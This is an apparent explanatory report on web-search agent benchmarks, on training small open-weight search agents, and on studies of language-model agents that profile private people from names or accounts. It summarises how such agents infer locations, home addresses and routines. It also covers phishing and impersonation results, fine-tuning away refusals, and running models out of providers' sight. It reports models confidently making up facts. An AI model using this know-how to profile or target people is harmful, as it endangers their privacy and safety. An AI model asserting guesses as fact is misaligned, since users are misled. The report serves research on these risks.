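An agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp gives the expected answer to about 1,139 of its 1,266 questions. OpenAI's human trainers gave the expected answer to about a quarter. The best agents can therefore find, or recall and confirm, most of the obscure facts that experienced people gave up on, at least when the clues are reliable, the question has an answer, and the agent is allowed a lot of searching.

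BrowseComp scores have little room left to improve. If BrowseComp has the same share of faulty questions that *FineVerify* found in BrowseComp-Plus, about 63 of its questions are faulty. An agent that scored 98% would have to match the question writers' answers on many of the faulty questions, which might suggest that it had seen those answers.

Anthropic has already moved partly to reporting other tests. The search section of its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult academic questions) and DRACO (which has agents write research reports in response to real users' requests). The card's main table of results does not include BrowseComp.

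The score also doesn't measure what an answer costs, and two agents with the same headline score could differ greatly in price. Anthropic plots Opus 5's score against the average cost per question. Opus 5's list price is $5 per million input tokens, so a search that used the full ten million could cost about $50 if all of them were input at full price. Most searches use far fewer, and re-reading earlier text is usually cheaper. For someone searching for thousands of people, price may matter more than the last few points of accuracy.

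The score also doesn't reward a model for admitting when it doesn't know, and more accurate models aren't always better at admitting it. Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher on BrowseComp than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that it made up facts slightly more often, despite being more accurate overall. Testers also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions without web access, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An agent with web access might behave differently, since it can check its guesses.

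Guessing does the most harm when some questions have no answer. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions, of which only 500 can be answered from the web. It answers 90% of those correctly and never abstains, so it gives 450 right answers and 550 wrong ones, a precision of 45%. If it abstained on four-fifths of the unanswerable questions, its precision would rise to 75%. Its BrowseComp score would be 90% in both cases, because every BrowseComp question has an answer.

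## Tests with a fixed set of documents and tests of wide collection

An agent that answers a BrowseComp question on the live web relies on both a language model and a search engine, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed. The agent may have succeeded because the model wrote a good query or because the search engine returned useful results for a poor one. Outsiders can't tell which happened because search companies don't publish how they rank pages.

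Nobody can repeat the result exactly either. Website owners add, change and delete pages, and search companies revise their rankings, so the same query can return different pages a month later. Some of the new pages may contain leaked answers. Chen and colleagues, who built BrowseComp-Plus, cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam had leaked onto one site, Hugging Face.

BrowseComp-Plus avoids these problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents and a search tool that the tester runs locally. The tester can then change the model and keep the search tool, or the reverse.

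### Building the collection

BrowseComp came with questions and answers but not the pages that support them. To find those pages, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and told it to search the web for evidence for every clue. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. The team dropped another 137 because one or more of their pages failed to download, sometimes because o3 had made up the address.

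Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the words that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the pages provided. If not, they searched for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed. When students checked samples of each other's work, they agreed a little over 80% of the time, so some labels are debatable.

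About a third of BrowseComp's questions were dropped. Many had evidence that was hard to assemble even for someone who knew the answer, so the remaining questions are probably somewhat easier.

A collection with only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the team added misleading ones. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team sent these to Google and collected up to 100 results for each. For the question about the bread publication, these searches might return pages about other assistant professors in West Bengal.

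The final collection has 100,195 documents that average 5,179 words. The average question has about six supporting documents, three of which contain the answer, and 76 misleading ones.

### The same models with a better search tool

Chen and colleagues compared two main search tools. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can therefore match "ferry company" with "boat operator", which share no words. With either tool, a search returned five documents, and the agent saw roughly the first 400 words of each.

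| Model | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy with embeddings | Searches with keywords | Searches with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The better tool added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's. Most models also needed one or two fewer searches per question, probably because their early searches found more useful documents. GPT-5 scored 59.9% on the live web with Google's search service, but this doesn't show that the embedding tool is better than Google, because Google had to search a vastly larger set of pages.

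The model still mattered a great deal. With the same embedding tool, GPT-5 answered almost seven times as many questions as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that often didn't search at all, despite instructions to use the tool. The smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 34.6% at its highest, while its searches rose from about 2 per question to 24. The higher setting also lets the model reason for longer, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain.

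When the whole question was used as the query, the top five results contained 1.2% of the supporting documents with keyword search and 14.5% with embedding search. By writing and revising its own queries, GPT-5 found 62% with keyword search and 79% with embedding search.

The team also tested the models without search by giving them all the supporting documents for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, and reviewers confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the rest. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 10.4% when it had to search for documents itself. The difficulty of these questions therefore lies mostly in finding the right pages, and a free model can do much of the reading once someone has found them.

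### Whether the results carry over to the web

BrowseComp-Plus has 100,195 documents, far fewer than the web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) criticizes it as relatively small and introduces BrowseComp-Wikipedia, where the agent has to find the right page among tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. *CORE* (November 2026) reports results on both tests, using 232 questions for the Wikipedia version.

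Chen and colleagues had tested the effect of size by expanding the collection to 9,771,311 documents. They call this a tenfold increase, but it is nearly a hundredfold. Embedding search still beat keyword search, but by a smaller margin. With Qwen3-32B, the margin fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team tested only two weak models, so the results don't show how much GPT-5 would lose with the larger collection.

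The evidence from training is more encouraging. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) found that agents trained on fixed collections of documents did as well on the live web as agents trained with live search. At least some of what an agent learns from a fixed collection therefore also works on the live web.

Results from 2026 also show that a score can depend heavily on the tester's rules. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 steps on 354 of the 830 questions. The testers counted all of those as wrong, so the model could not have scored above 57%. The number of searches reported also depends on how the tester counts them. *CORE* counts several queries sent together as one search, so an agent that groups its queries can appear to search less than one that sends them separately.

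Small models still score low on the test. *CAFE* (2026) reports that training raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 4.4% to 7.7%. Answers had to match the reference text exactly, which is stricter than the usual grading.

Other researchers are using the fixed collection to change one part of an agent at a time:

- *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tests whether keyword search is enough for stronger models if they can also browse the results and read whole documents. Access to whole documents had already raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% in the original experiments.
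- *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) removes the search index and lets the agent go through the files with a computer's command-line tools.
- *LiveBrowseComp* removes every supporting document, so that an agent that still answers correctly is probably relying on memory.

### WideSearch and the scoring of incomplete lists

All these tests require one answer, but many real requests are for a complete list, such as every job opening that meets certain criteria. Even if each entry is easy to find, an agent has to find all of them and avoid mixing up their details.

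*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks of this kind, built from real user requests, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows. The English tasks require about 940 separate facts on average, and the Chinese tasks about 2,000. People who worked through 100 of the tasks spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task.

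The strictest score is the *success rate*, the share of tables with no missing, extra or wrong entries. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each fact right 99.9% of the time would produce a perfect table of 1,000 facts only 37% of the time.

To give credit for partial lists, the testers use *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct list has 100 rows and an agent returns 60, of which 54 are right, its precision is 90%, its recall is 54% and its F1 is 67.5%. An agent that returns only ten rows, all correct, has 100% precision but an F1 of 18%. F1 therefore penalizes both short, cautious lists and long lists padded with guesses.

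WideSearch calculates F1 for whole rows and for single items. If a concert's row has five items and only the venue is wrong, the whole row counts as wrong in the first score, but only one item does in the second.

| System (2025) | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
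| One person working alone | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

The human figures come from ten people who did two tasks each, so 20% means four perfect tables out of 20. Participants could take as long as they liked and use any tool, including AI assistants.

Recall was lower than precision, so the agents erred mainly by leaving things out. They often failed to split a request into all its parts, or gave up after one unsuccessful search. Sometimes they misread a page they had found or made up facts when a search returned nothing. Some refused to answer because the list would be too long.

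Repeated attempts helped with single facts much more than with whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran the Kimi K2 model up to 128 times per task. When only the best attempt at each task was counted, the model's item F1 came close to 80%, but it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of tasks. A user without the answer key couldn't have picked out the best attempts.

Agents have since become much better at collecting single facts. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran WideSearch with four models and four search providers. In August 2026, its best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search and up to 25 rounds of searching, reached an item F1 of 84.0%. That is slightly higher than the score of the people working alone, although they did only 20 of the tasks.

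Tasks that combine long lists with obscure facts were harder still in 2025. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) reports an average success rate of 2.39% on such tasks.

### WANDR

*WANDR*, which the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2026, tests wide collection. Its 500 tasks call for 170,495 records, each with a web page as evidence. According to gmagazine, Perplexity based the tasks on patterns in how people use its products, with identifying details removed.

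One task is to find at least 70 US companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, the agent has to supply one page that confirms the appointment and another that confirms the stock listing, which makes at least 140 records. Other tasks have more levels, such as a number of companies, several employees at each and several pages about each employee.

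WANDR grades answers without an answer key. Its grading program downloads each cited page again, checks that the quoted passages appear there, and has a language model judge whether they support the claim. The program can therefore grade open-ended lists that nobody has compiled before. It also merges duplicates, so an agent can't fill its list by repeating an entry.

*Soft* scores give partial credit for an incomplete entry, and *hard* scores count only entries with every record correct. For example, a task might ask for ten companies with four records each, and an agent might submit eight companies, four of them complete and four with half their records right. The hard score would count only the four complete entries, while the soft score would also give partial credit for the other four.

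| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 67% |
| Hard | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 44% |

Perplexity tested six commercial systems. Its own came first, with a soft F1 of 36.3% and a hard F1 of 13.3%. Anthropic's system came second with 24.9% and 7.2%, and the other four scored at most 12.1% and 3.5%. At a higher effort setting, Perplexity's system reached a soft F1 of 44.7%. Perplexity wrote the test and drew on its own users' requests, which may have favored its system.

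As in WideSearch, every system's recall was lower than its precision. The systems found between 61% and 95% of the top-level entries, such as companies, and missed more at each level below. An agent that completes 80% of the work at each of three levels finishes with about half the records.

Perplexity's system usually found a usable page, but 41.4% of its pages failed some requirement of the task, and 57.5% of its quoted passages didn't support the full claim. Its soft F1 would have been 53.1% if the grader had checked only page retrieval.

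### Lists of people

Compiling every available fact about one person is a wide collection task, and so is finding one fact about many people, such as the home town of everyone who signed a petition. The tasks in these tests come from ordinary requests, so applying the tests to misuse is an inference, but a small one. WANDR includes a task on former heads of research at drug companies, and gmagazine lists recruiting as a use, with supporting profile pages for each candidate. The same structure would work for a list of a clinic's staff.

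Strict scores probably understate this risk. A market analyst may have little use for a table with half its rows missing, but someone who wants to intimidate a clinic's staff could do harm with the names of half of them. Wrong entries add to the harm, since a list of 1,000 names with 90% precision includes 100 people who don't belong on it.

Bulk collection is also cheap. Perplexity's system cost an average of $5.20 per WANDR task, or about 1.5 cents per record requested, although many of those records were missing or poorly supported. Facts about private people could cost more to collect because less is published about them. For example, companies often issue a press release when they hire a finance chief, but not when they hire a receptionist.

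## How small open-weight models are trained to search

A request to Perplexity's or OpenAI's agent passes through the company's computers, so the company can refuse or record it, or close the user's account. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer instead. Until recently, models small enough to run on an ordinary computer could barely search. A search agent with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered 3.3% of BrowseComp's questions in July 2025, and one with 4 billion answered 44.6% in December 2026.

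Newer small models were better to begin with, but much of the gain came from training them on large numbers of difficult search questions.

### Questions written by machine

People wrote BrowseComp's questions by hand, working backwards from the answers. Training a model to search takes thousands of questions, and training on BrowseComp's own would ruin it as a test, so developers automated the same method to write new ones.

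*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes an early version from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A program picks a rarely mentioned subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It searches the web for that subject and notes the people, places and things connected to it. Then it picks one of those and repeats the process. Sometimes it returns to an earlier subject and looks for another connection, so it builds a network with many cross-links instead of a single chain. It stops when the network has a set number of links.

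Suppose the program starts from a lighthouse. One page names the engineer who designed it and another names a ship that sank nearby. A search for the engineer leads to a school where he taught. The program can use this part of the network to generate a question whose answer is the lighthouse, with the engineer, the school and the ship as clues.

The program also replaces exact details with vaguer ones. A school founded in 1887 might become "a school from the late 19th century". In Li and colleagues' examples, an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s" and an exact figure becomes "a market share of less than 1%".

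One of the real questions concerns an early Christian hymn whose author died around the middle of the fifth century. The solver has to name a scientific record of past environmental conditions whose only connection to the author is that it ends in the year the author died. The answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450.

WebSailor's questions were much harder than those in WebDancer, an earlier training set. OpenAI's o4-mini model, with web access, correctly answered 90.2% of WebDancer's questions, 47.3% of WebSailor's and 26.3% of BrowseComp's. Li and colleagues then discarded solutions that took five or fewer searches and page visits, and later dropped any question that the model in training got right in all eight attempts.

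Some of the difficulty came from faults in the questions. Li and colleagues could ensure that the intended answer met the clues, but not that it was the only one that did. Another of their printed examples asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, but the answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mistake. A model that found the right piece would be marked wrong. Training can still work despite some faults like this if most of the answers are right.

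### Imitation, then trial and error

WebSailor's training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate successful searches by larger open-weight models. Li and colleagues had the larger models attempt the questions and kept only the attempts that ended in the right answer. The larger models' long reasoning would have filled the smaller model's context window, so they kept the searches and page visits but had another model write a short reason for each step. Just over 2,000 examples were enough for this stage.

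The second stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. WebSailor's model made several attempts at each question. An attempt earned 0.9 points for a right answer, as judged by another language model, and 0.1 points for following the required format.

The training program compared each attempt with the others at the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and all eight follow the format. The right ones get a reward of 1.0 and the wrong ones 0.1, for an average of 0.325. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones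 less likely.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This usually happens when a weak model faces hard questions, so Li and colleagues first trained their model by imitation. When they skipped that stage, the model ended up scoring lower, especially on BrowseComp, and searching less.

Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. Its success rate on a single try rose by a much larger proportion than its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

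The agent earns 1.0 points for a correct name and 0.1 for either a wrong name or "not found". The training therefore favors guessing, as BrowseComp's own scoring does, which puts people at risk of being misidentified.

The largest WebSailor model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 12.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research three months earlier. WebSailor scored 30.1% on the Chinese version, beating ByteDance's Doubao. Training mattered more than size. WebSailor's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% on BrowseComp, while WebDancer's 32-billion-parameter agent scored 2.5%.

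### DR Tulu 2 and the simulated web

WebSailor's agents searched with Google, and most open agents since have also trained on the live web through paid search services. This is slow and expensive. One attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches, and a full training run can take about 10 million, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

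DR Tulu 2 is a 4-billion-parameter agent that Ai2 trained without live searches. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, built three simulated search environments, one each for the general web, financial filings and scientific literature.

The process began with a collection of documents and a small set of starting points, such as names or facts. A research agent explored the collection from each starting point, then wrote a question and the criteria for grading an answer. The system predicted what an agent would search for to answer these questions, ran those searches on the real web once, and stored the pages. During training, the model searched only this stored copy.

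| Per training run | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The fees don't cover the processors that run the model, so training an agent like this still costs far more than $17.52. But the savings let Ai2 train its model on longer searches, with up to 150 queries and page visits per attempt. Some earlier open agents trained with as few as ten.

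Earlier researchers had reported that models that learn to search a stored copy well can struggle on the real web. Chen and colleagues checked for this gap by testing three versions of their model on the live web. The untrained version had an average accuracy of 27.5%, the one trained on the live web reached 35.4%, and the one trained in simulation reached 38.2%. The 2.8-point difference between the trained versions is too small to show that training in simulation is better, but it gives no sign that it is worse.

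With the same training questions, a model learned more from a simulation that included the pages it was likely to look for than from one limited to a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. It also did better on the live web after training with a weaker search tool than after training with a stronger one. The model trained with the weaker tool searched more persistently, perhaps because it had needed to keep trying when results were poor.

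DR Tulu 2 also skipped the imitation stage, which had provided most of the improvement in the first DR Tulu, from 2025. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* lists an average score across seven tests of 38.6 for the original model, 56.0 after imitation and 63.7 after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu 2 began from a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which already answered over a quarter of the questions in the live-web comparison, so it had some successes to learn from at the start. Without the imitation stage, a developer doesn't need a stronger model to copy, so the companies that own the strongest models can't prevent this kind of training by withholding their outputs.

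### Small models and the largest open ones

Across ten tests of web, financial and scientific research, DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3. The best earlier open research agent, the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch, averaged 39.6. DR Tulu 2 came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times its size. Qwen3.5-397B had no special training as a research agent, so the comparison shows how much such training can make up for a model's small size.

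The strongest open-weight models are still far better at BrowseComp:

| Model | Released | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | July 2025 | 3 billion | 3.3% |
| WebSailor-72B | July 2025 | 72 billion | 12.0% |
| DR Tulu 2 | December 2026 | 4 billion | 44.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 92.1% |

DR Tulu 2's score is close to what OpenAI's Deep Research achieved in April 2025, and well above the human trainers' result.

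Kimi K3.1 Pro is also close to the best closed models in general ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The index covers much more than searching, though, and on BrowseComp the best open and closed models are nearly level.

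A model's size affects who can run it privately. At one byte per parameter, DR Tulu 2 takes up about 4 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2,800 gigabytes at the same precision, which would require about 35 specialized processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government or a large company could afford them, but most people would pay Moonshot or another host to run the model, and the host could monitor how they use it.

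### Running an agent without a provider

When a person runs a model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests, so no provider can notice that a user has asked for the home addresses of 40 nurses and close the account. The developer can't withdraw the model either, because copies remain on other people's machines.

A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but refusals are learned in training, and someone who has the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing. License terms are no stronger a safeguard. Ai2 released the first DR Tulu under Apache 2.0, which lets people alter and redistribute the model. Ai2 states on the model page that the model is intended for research and education under its guidelines for responsible use, but Ai2 can't see whether a user follows them.

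Developers can also remove a dangerous ability before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's parameters. Removing the ability to find people would be much harder. Hacking draws on specialized material that a developer can leave out of training, but an agent traces a private person with the same steps it uses to trace a lighthouse engineer.

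Ai2 has released DR Tulu 2's training code and simulated environments along with the model. Ai2 found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent at a new kind of research task. This helps a university train an agent to search its own archive, but it would also help someone train one to find people. The model's average score of 49.3 on Ai2's ten tests doesn't show how well it can find private individuals, because none of the tests directly measures that skill.

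DR Tulu 2 misses more than half of BrowseComp's questions, so it is a poor tool for identifying one particular person. It is better suited to long lists of targets, where even partial results can do harm.

### Search services and access to pages

A downloaded model contains no up-to-date copy of the web, so it still needs a search service and a way to open pages. The first DR Tulu can run on a user's own computer, but the user has to connect it to search and browsing tools (Ai2, *DR Tulu*, 2025). WebSailor used Google to search and another company's service to retrieve pages. These companies can limit an account, charge for it or shut it down.

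The Chinese AI company DeepSeek charges only $0.75 per 1,000 web searches and limits each account to five searches per second, according to Rijo's *DeepSeek prices web search for AI agents at $0.75 per 1,000 calls* (2026). An investigation with 100 searches therefore costs 7.5 cents. An account running at the limit all day could make 432,000 searches, enough for 4,320 such investigations, for $324. In November, DeepSeek stopped charging separately for searches made through the models it hosts, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek drops separate fees for model-triggered web searches* (2026), but people who run their own models don't benefit from that change.

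A search company could still notice misuse, but unlike the provider of a complete agent, it doesn't see the user's original request or the agent's final answer. A search for the results of a village running race looks harmless, even if the agent is using it to find out where someone lives. Repeated searches for the same person's name would be easier to spot, and searches for a long list of names from one account would be even easier.

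Ai2's training method also shows how an agent can search without relying on a search company. Its model searched stored pages on Ai2's own machines, and anyone with a copy of a forum's posts could set up a similar search. A forum can make its posts harder to copy by blocking automated visitors or requiring a login.

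## Building a profile from a name or an account

Other researchers have directly measured how well an agent can investigate a private person, which Ai2's tests don't do. Some started from an account and worked out what its posts reveal about the writer, while others started from a name and collected information about that person from the web.

### What ordinary posts reveal

A forum user who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" has probably revealed their city, because drivers make that turn mainly in Melbourne. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how a language model can infer a fact that the writer never stated.

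The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. They read the comments, which took about 112 hours, and noted each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever they could work it out. Then they asked nine models for the same facts. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

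These percentages measure agreement with careful readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. They cover only the 1,066 facts that the researchers had found and felt fairly sure of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each user). A made-up age for someone who had never hinted at theirs didn't lower a model's score.

Deleting the obvious clues from people's comments protected them only partly. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out place names, ages, organizations and similar details, and GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of the locations correctly. The tool worked best on facts that users had stated outright. On the facts the researchers had found hardest to infer, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, because slang and context remained.

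### Models with web access

The models in that study read only what the researchers gave them. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) let three models search the web and open pages, and tested them on collecting personal data, impersonating people and writing targeted phishing emails. They used the versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash sold in July 2024, which much stronger models have since superseded.

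For the data collection, the team gave each model the name of a university and asked for its computer science professors and their contact details. Gemini refused. The other two produced these results across ten universities:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
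| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

With search alone, the models took about nine seconds and cost about two cents per person. Kim and colleagues describe the 95.9% as precision, but they asked for each contact detail five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was right. Someone without the answer key wouldn't know which answer to use.

Web access made the lists of names much more reliable. Without it, Claude produced 1,384 names, of which only 795 (57%) were right.

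For the impersonation test, the models wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Three language models, acting as judges, rated 93.9% of GPT-4o's posts as authentic when the post recommended AI research, and 73.5% when it said that language models are highly secure against misuse. Without web access, the rate for the posts about security was 40.8%. The team had no genuine posts by the professors on these subjects for comparison, so the ratings show only that the posts seemed plausible to the judges.

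Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Kim and colleagues had 60 people each judge seven emails that the models had written for them, starting from just their email address. The share of participants who said they would click the link in GPT-4o's general-purpose emails was 20% with web search and 10% without it. The figures for Claude were 26.7% and 21.7%, and its most effective version reached 46.7%. These are survey answers from people who knew that a model had written the emails, so they are weak evidence of what they would do with a busy inbox.

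### AutoProfiler

Du, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied pseudonymous accounts in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, reads an account's history and records anything personal it can infer, not just facts on a fixed list.

AutoProfiler divides the work among four agents. One plans the next step, and another fetches the posts in batches of ten. A third infers facts from the posts and rates its confidence in each fact from 1 to 5, and the fourth merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler keeps a running list of facts instead of the full text, so it can process more than 1,500 comments without filling the model's context window.

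Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit accounts, which averaged 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 facts per person, and about 56% of these were sensitive but hard to trace to anyone, such as a health problem or a family conflict. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier, and those who shared the most sensitive details tended to share the fewest identifying ones. Even so, the team could narrow each of the ten most identifiable users to fewer than five candidates on LinkedIn.

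AutoProfiler's accuracy depends partly on who judged it. These are the results with GPT-4:

| Accounts | Basis for judging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Active Reddit users | two of the authors judged a sample | 100% of facts with confidence 4 or 5 |
| Public figures on Twitter | a separate copy of GPT-4 used what it had learned in training | 86% |
| Academic researchers on Twitter | the authors checked professional web pages | 88% |
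| PhD students on Twitter | the authors checked professional web pages | 90% |
| 300 invented users | an answer key | 76% (income) to 95% (occupation) |

The authors didn't know who the Reddit users were, so the perfect score means only that they found each inference convincing. The result for public figures is also weak evidence, because a copy of the same model did the grading. The checks against professional pages and the answer key are more informative, and they show somewhat lower accuracy.

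When both methods ran on GPT-4 and were scored against the answer key, AutoProfiler was 95.4% accurate for occupation and 88.1% for location, compared with 73.9% and 80.0% for the earlier method from Staab and colleagues. Llama-3, an open-weight model, did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the Twitter accounts, at 82% to 84%, so people can do this kind of profiling without going through a model provider.

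Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler is more than 120 times as fast as a human profiler, at one-fiftieth of the cost. It took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per Twitter account, and they estimate that a person would need roughly an hour. The cost comparison therefore depends on valuing an hour of a profiler's time at about $30. The Twitter accounts were also short. The average Reddit history in the study contained about 14 times as much text and would have cost more to process.

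### Three tiers of personal information

An agent that starts from a name can draw on many sites instead of one account. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts what such an agent can learn into three tiers by how much inference each requires. Suppose the agent is looking into an invented person called Marta.

- *Direct identifiable information* appears openly on a page. A choir's website lists Marta's full name and email address, and a keyword search finds them.
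- *Contextually inferred information* follows from a single source that doesn't state it. Marta writes that she is glad to be off nights and that the new handover forms on the ward are useless. She is probably a nurse.
- *Aggregated mosaic information* appears only when the agent combines sources. The choir rehearses on Tuesday evenings, a running club posts photos of Marta every Thursday evening, and a newsletter profile mentions that she lives alone. Her home is probably empty at those times.

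The choir, the running club and the newsletter each had a harmless reason for publishing their information, and none of them published the fact a burglar would want.

Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to gather the information in each tier. The ratings rose with each tier in all six situations surveyed, including dating and communication between neighbors. But participants disagreed widely about whether investigating someone through public information invades their privacy at all. Many people seem to object to the finished profile but are unsure whether compiling it was wrong.

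### An agent that starts from a name

To measure the risk, Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer. It starts with a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university, and searches in up to five rounds. In each round it drops results that look irrelevant or seem to be about someone else, then reads the remaining pages and examines their photos. It adds, corrects or deletes entries in its record, looks for conclusions it can draw by combining several sources, and chooses what to search for next.

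The main test used 30 first authors of papers at a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part. For comparison, three computer science PhD students did the same task by hand.

| Searcher | Refused | Time per person | Facts per person | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 21 minutes | 95.9 | 93.1% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 30% | 5 minutes | 70.3 | 92.4% |
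| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 3% | 14 minutes | 100.7 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search and reasoning | 0% | 5 minutes | 9.2 | 92.4% |
| PhD students | | 18 minutes | 15.4 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues summarize the results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. No single row of the main test's results supports all three figures. The $3 figure is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate but refused to profile nine of the 30 people.

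The agent found about six times as many facts as the students, who made no mistakes but were not professional investigators. With Gemini, about seven of the 96 statements in an average profile were wrong, compared with about 21 of 101 with GPT-4.1. Many of GPT-4.1's errors concerned personality, values and beliefs, where only 21% of its statements were correct, compared with 98% of Gemini's.

The number of facts also overstates the intrusion. The largest categories were professional accomplishments and links to the person's own pages, and survey participants rated accomplishments among the least sensitive information, at 3.1 out of 7. They rated health and finances the most sensitive, at 7.0, but the agent found almost nothing about either. It did better on current location and on present and past home addresses, which together were rated 6.9. About 87% of its findings on these were correct.

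A second test gives better evidence about people outside computer science. Thirty volunteers of varied ages and occupations let the agent, running on GPT-4.1, investigate them, then checked every item. They confirmed about 68 facts per person, 92.3% of those the agent reported. The agent took six minutes on average. Only 70.4% of the web addresses it supplied were valid, so a reader couldn't always trace a fact to its source.

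One volunteer had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. The agent used the pattern in these posts to infer the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post contained any of these facts.

### Defenses for providers, individuals and publishers

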